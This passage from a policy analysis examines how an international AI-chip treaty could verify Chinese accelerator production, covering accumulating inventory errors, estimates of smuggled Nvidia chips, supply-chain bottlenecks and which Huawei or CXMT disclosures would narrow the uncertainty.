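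China could divide the hidden chips among many sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably spot data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, as long as nobody is trying to conceal them. If the hidden chips were spread over 29 sites of that size, each site could still reach the treaty's training limit in a little over a day.

The draft treaty would also let its governing council cap yearly production. A count of inputs could show that China had complied only if the upper bound it gave were below the cap. If the cap were 1.5 million and the bound 2 million, the count would not rule out a violation.

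### Errors in a running inventory

Accelerators last for several years, so an agreement would have to cover all the chips a country has as well as each year's production. A verifier could keep a running inventory by adding each year's output and subtracting chips that have gone out of use, but the errors in the yearly estimates would build up.

If each year's estimate could be wrong by an amount E, the error in the total after n years is:

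E × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two years. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are always the same. The table uses an output of 1.5 million a year and a yearly error of 500,000.

| Years | Total output | Error if ρ = 0 | Error if ρ = 0.25 | Error if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 million | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| 2 | 3 million | 0.7 million | 0.8 million | 1 million |
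| 5 | 7.5 million | 1.1 million | 1.6 million | 2.5 million |
| 10 | 15 million | 1.6 million | 2.9 million | 5 million |

The error in the inventory is 33% in the first year. If the yearly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the inventory error falls to 11% after ten years. If they are fully shared, the inventory error stays at 33%. With a correlation of 0.25, it falls to 19% after ten years and would never fall below about 17%.

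Many errors in estimates of Chinese output would be shared across years, because analysts use many of the same yields and recipes every year. Errors about timing are an exception. If Huawei used a million more stockpiled HBM stacks in 2025 than analysts thought, it had a million fewer left for 2026. The estimate for 2025 would then be too low and the estimate for 2026 too high, but the errors would cancel in the two-year total.

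Deliberate cheating builds up like a fully shared error, because a country can hide chips every year. With a gap of 500,000 chips a year, it could hide 2.5 million in five years, even if the verifier's errors were independent from year to year.

The inventory also needs a starting figure. For an agreement that began at the end of 2026, adding Patel and colleagues' figures for 2024 and 2025 to Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 gives about 2.8 million Ascend chips. Any error in that number would stay in the inventory until the chips wore out. A country could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken. The draft treaty would prevent this by counting every chip as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

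### Smuggled finished chips

Even a perfect count of Chinese production would miss finished chips from abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000.

The gap of 290,000 H100-equivalents in the example is therefore as large as the low end of this range and less than half the median. The example covers only one year, but the median estimate for smuggling in 2025 alone is 480,000. That is not far below the total computing power of the Ascends Huawei made that year, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 560,000 H100-equivalents.

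Epoch AI estimated the smuggling in two ways. For the first, it listed twelve alleged cases of chips that smugglers diverted or that went missing on their way to other countries. These cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost 90% of them from the Supermicro case and from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and reporters had found about a quarter of the total. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

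The Megaspeed figure comes from a calculation much like the declaration test. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or the catalogue may have been incomplete.

For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

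Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the first. Averaging makes the combined interval narrower than either original, but both estimates rely partly on the same news reports, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction. A cautious verifier would use a range closer to 180,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI allowed for shared errors within 2025. It divided the year into the periods before, during and after the American ban on Nvidia's H20, and multiplied the estimates for all three by the same random factor, because independent draws would have made the year's range artificially narrow. A running inventory of Ascend chips would need a similar adjustment across years.

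Smuggled chips are easier to account for from the seller's side, because Nvidia's production is much better known than Huawei's. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's worldwide data, which had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, which would roughly limit the size of the largest hidden cluster. An agreement could narrow this further with a register of existing chips. The draft treaty would give each country 120 days to list all its clusters above the 16-H100 threshold, with locations and serial numbers.

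### What proposed agreements assume

Most proposals would give inspectors access to chip factories. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a hypothetical agreement in which countries declare their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A country could cheat by underreporting the output of declared machines, hiding extra machines in a declared fab or building a secret fab. To catch this, inspectors could fit meters to the machines, compare purchases of materials with declared output, search for hidden rooms and check everything that leaves the site. Satellites and suppliers' sales records could help reveal secret fabs. Baker notes that each check has to be stricter than the overall goal, because the errors each check allows add up.

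*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also proposes a chain of custody, in which companies document each time they transfer or store components. Inspectors would visit the fabs, interview employees, audit inventories and confirm each fab's claimed capacity.

Inspectors with less access could use rougher bounds. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests bounding a fab's output from its floor area or number of lithography machines. The lithography bound would be very loose in China, where the scanners bought in 2024 alone could support at least 30 times as many Ascends as Epoch AI expects for 2026.

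#### The assumed bottlenecks

These proposals treat monitoring as feasible largely because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on ASML's monopoly on EUV machines, TSMC's dominance of advanced logic and packaging, and the three big HBM makers. The notes to the draft treaty give a similar list. Scher and Thiergart expect that tracking critical components such as EUV machines could prevent covert chip production for years, but warn that this depends on whether other ways of making chips become viable.

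China can already make AI chips with SMIC's DUV scanners, CXMT's memory and domestic packaging plants. In Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, 990,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends need no EUV machine and no HBM from the three big makers, and these chips provide 57% of the computing power. Another 430,000 depend on foreign HBM that China had stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025, which inspectors would miss if they started monitoring Samsung and SK Hynix now. Chinese-made scanners would eventually make ASML's sales records less useful too.

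Scher and colleagues consider monitoring feasible, though they acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain. The bottlenecks they identify cover the great majority of the world's AI computing power, since Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. But they argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world total. By that standard Huawei's output matters a great deal, because the 880,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's forecast are 55,000 times the treaty's threshold for monitoring a cluster.

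The treaty's text suits China better than its notes do. It would require monitoring at every plant that makes AI chips, from HBM and logic production through packaging, and would halt production wherever monitoring was impossible. China would be a founding member, and only a handful of its companies make advanced logic or HBM. If China let inspectors in, they could probably cover those companies' plants.

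Inspectors would need a good definition of an AI chip. The notes suggest recognising one partly by its large amount of HBM, but the 950PR probably has none. Wasil and colleagues similarly suggest that inspectors could tell what kinds of chips a fab can make from the presence of an EUV machine. Inspectors who identified advanced fabs this way would miss SMIC's 7-nanometre lines, which don't use EUV.

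Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret fab could not make frontier AI chips today because it would have to be too large and complex. That is probably true in China as well, but undeclared production would be easier to hide in a known fab. SMIC could move a few per cent of its advanced wafers from phone processors to undeclared accelerators without building anything. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the central problem here.

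The history of nuclear inspections shows the risk of relying on declarations. Baker found that an international system designed mainly for declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. When inspectors later investigated secret sites, they were usually following tips from intelligence agencies.

### The most useful disclosure

The top of the combined range for 2026 is about 590,000 chips above the forecast of 1.5 million. A producer could shrink this gap by disclosing some of its own figures. The next table shows the estimated effect of each disclosure on the range, assuming that the errors are independent and the disclosed figures are true.

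| Disclosure | Remaining gap above 1.5 million |
|---|---|
| None | 590,000 |
| Huawei's packaging yield | 560,000 |
| CXMT's HBM wafers | 450,000 |
| CXMT's HBM wafers and yields | 370,000 |
| Finished packages of each model | counting errors and hidden plants |

Packaging figures would help most because every accelerator must go through a packaging plant, whatever memory it uses. HBM figures don't bound output of the 950PR, which makes up half of the forecast. Logic wafer figures would also help little while SMIC's capacity is much larger than Ascend needs, as Patel and colleagues expect. If inspectors could count packages to within 2%, the gap would shrink to about 30,000 chips, or 18,000 H100-equivalents, which is still more than a thousand times the treaty's cluster threshold.

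Inspectors would have to confirm the count at the plants, since an unverified packaging figure would be little more than a second declaration. A 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles set a precedent by allowing American and Soviet inspectors to continuously monitor the gates of certain former missile factories and check vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Accelerators would be harder to monitor because they are much smaller than missiles and China has many packaging companies. To package 500,000 extra 950s, a hidden line would need to process only about 1,600 wafers a month, a tenth of the capacity SJ Semiconductor is adding. Inspectors would therefore still need to compare the packaging count with the supply of logic and memory.

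Huawei would have good reasons to refuse a count by model. The count would show competitors how much it sells and could reveal how many chips it reserves for its own cloud or for state projects. If the count exceeded what legal memory supplies could support, it would be evidence of smuggling. American officials would learn from low output at plants short of HBM that their export controls were working and where to tighten them.

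Baker lists protecting secrets and preserving industrial competitiveness among the pressures that shaped nuclear inspections. Governments still accepted extensive disclosure, and the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But knowing those locations did not help either side cut off the other's supply of parts, and packaging data could help Washington do that to China. China might therefore insist that Washington not use the data to enforce or design export controls, but it would have little way to check that Washington kept the promise. Refusing to disclose the data would be only weak evidence of cheating, because an honest producer would have most of the same reasons to refuse.
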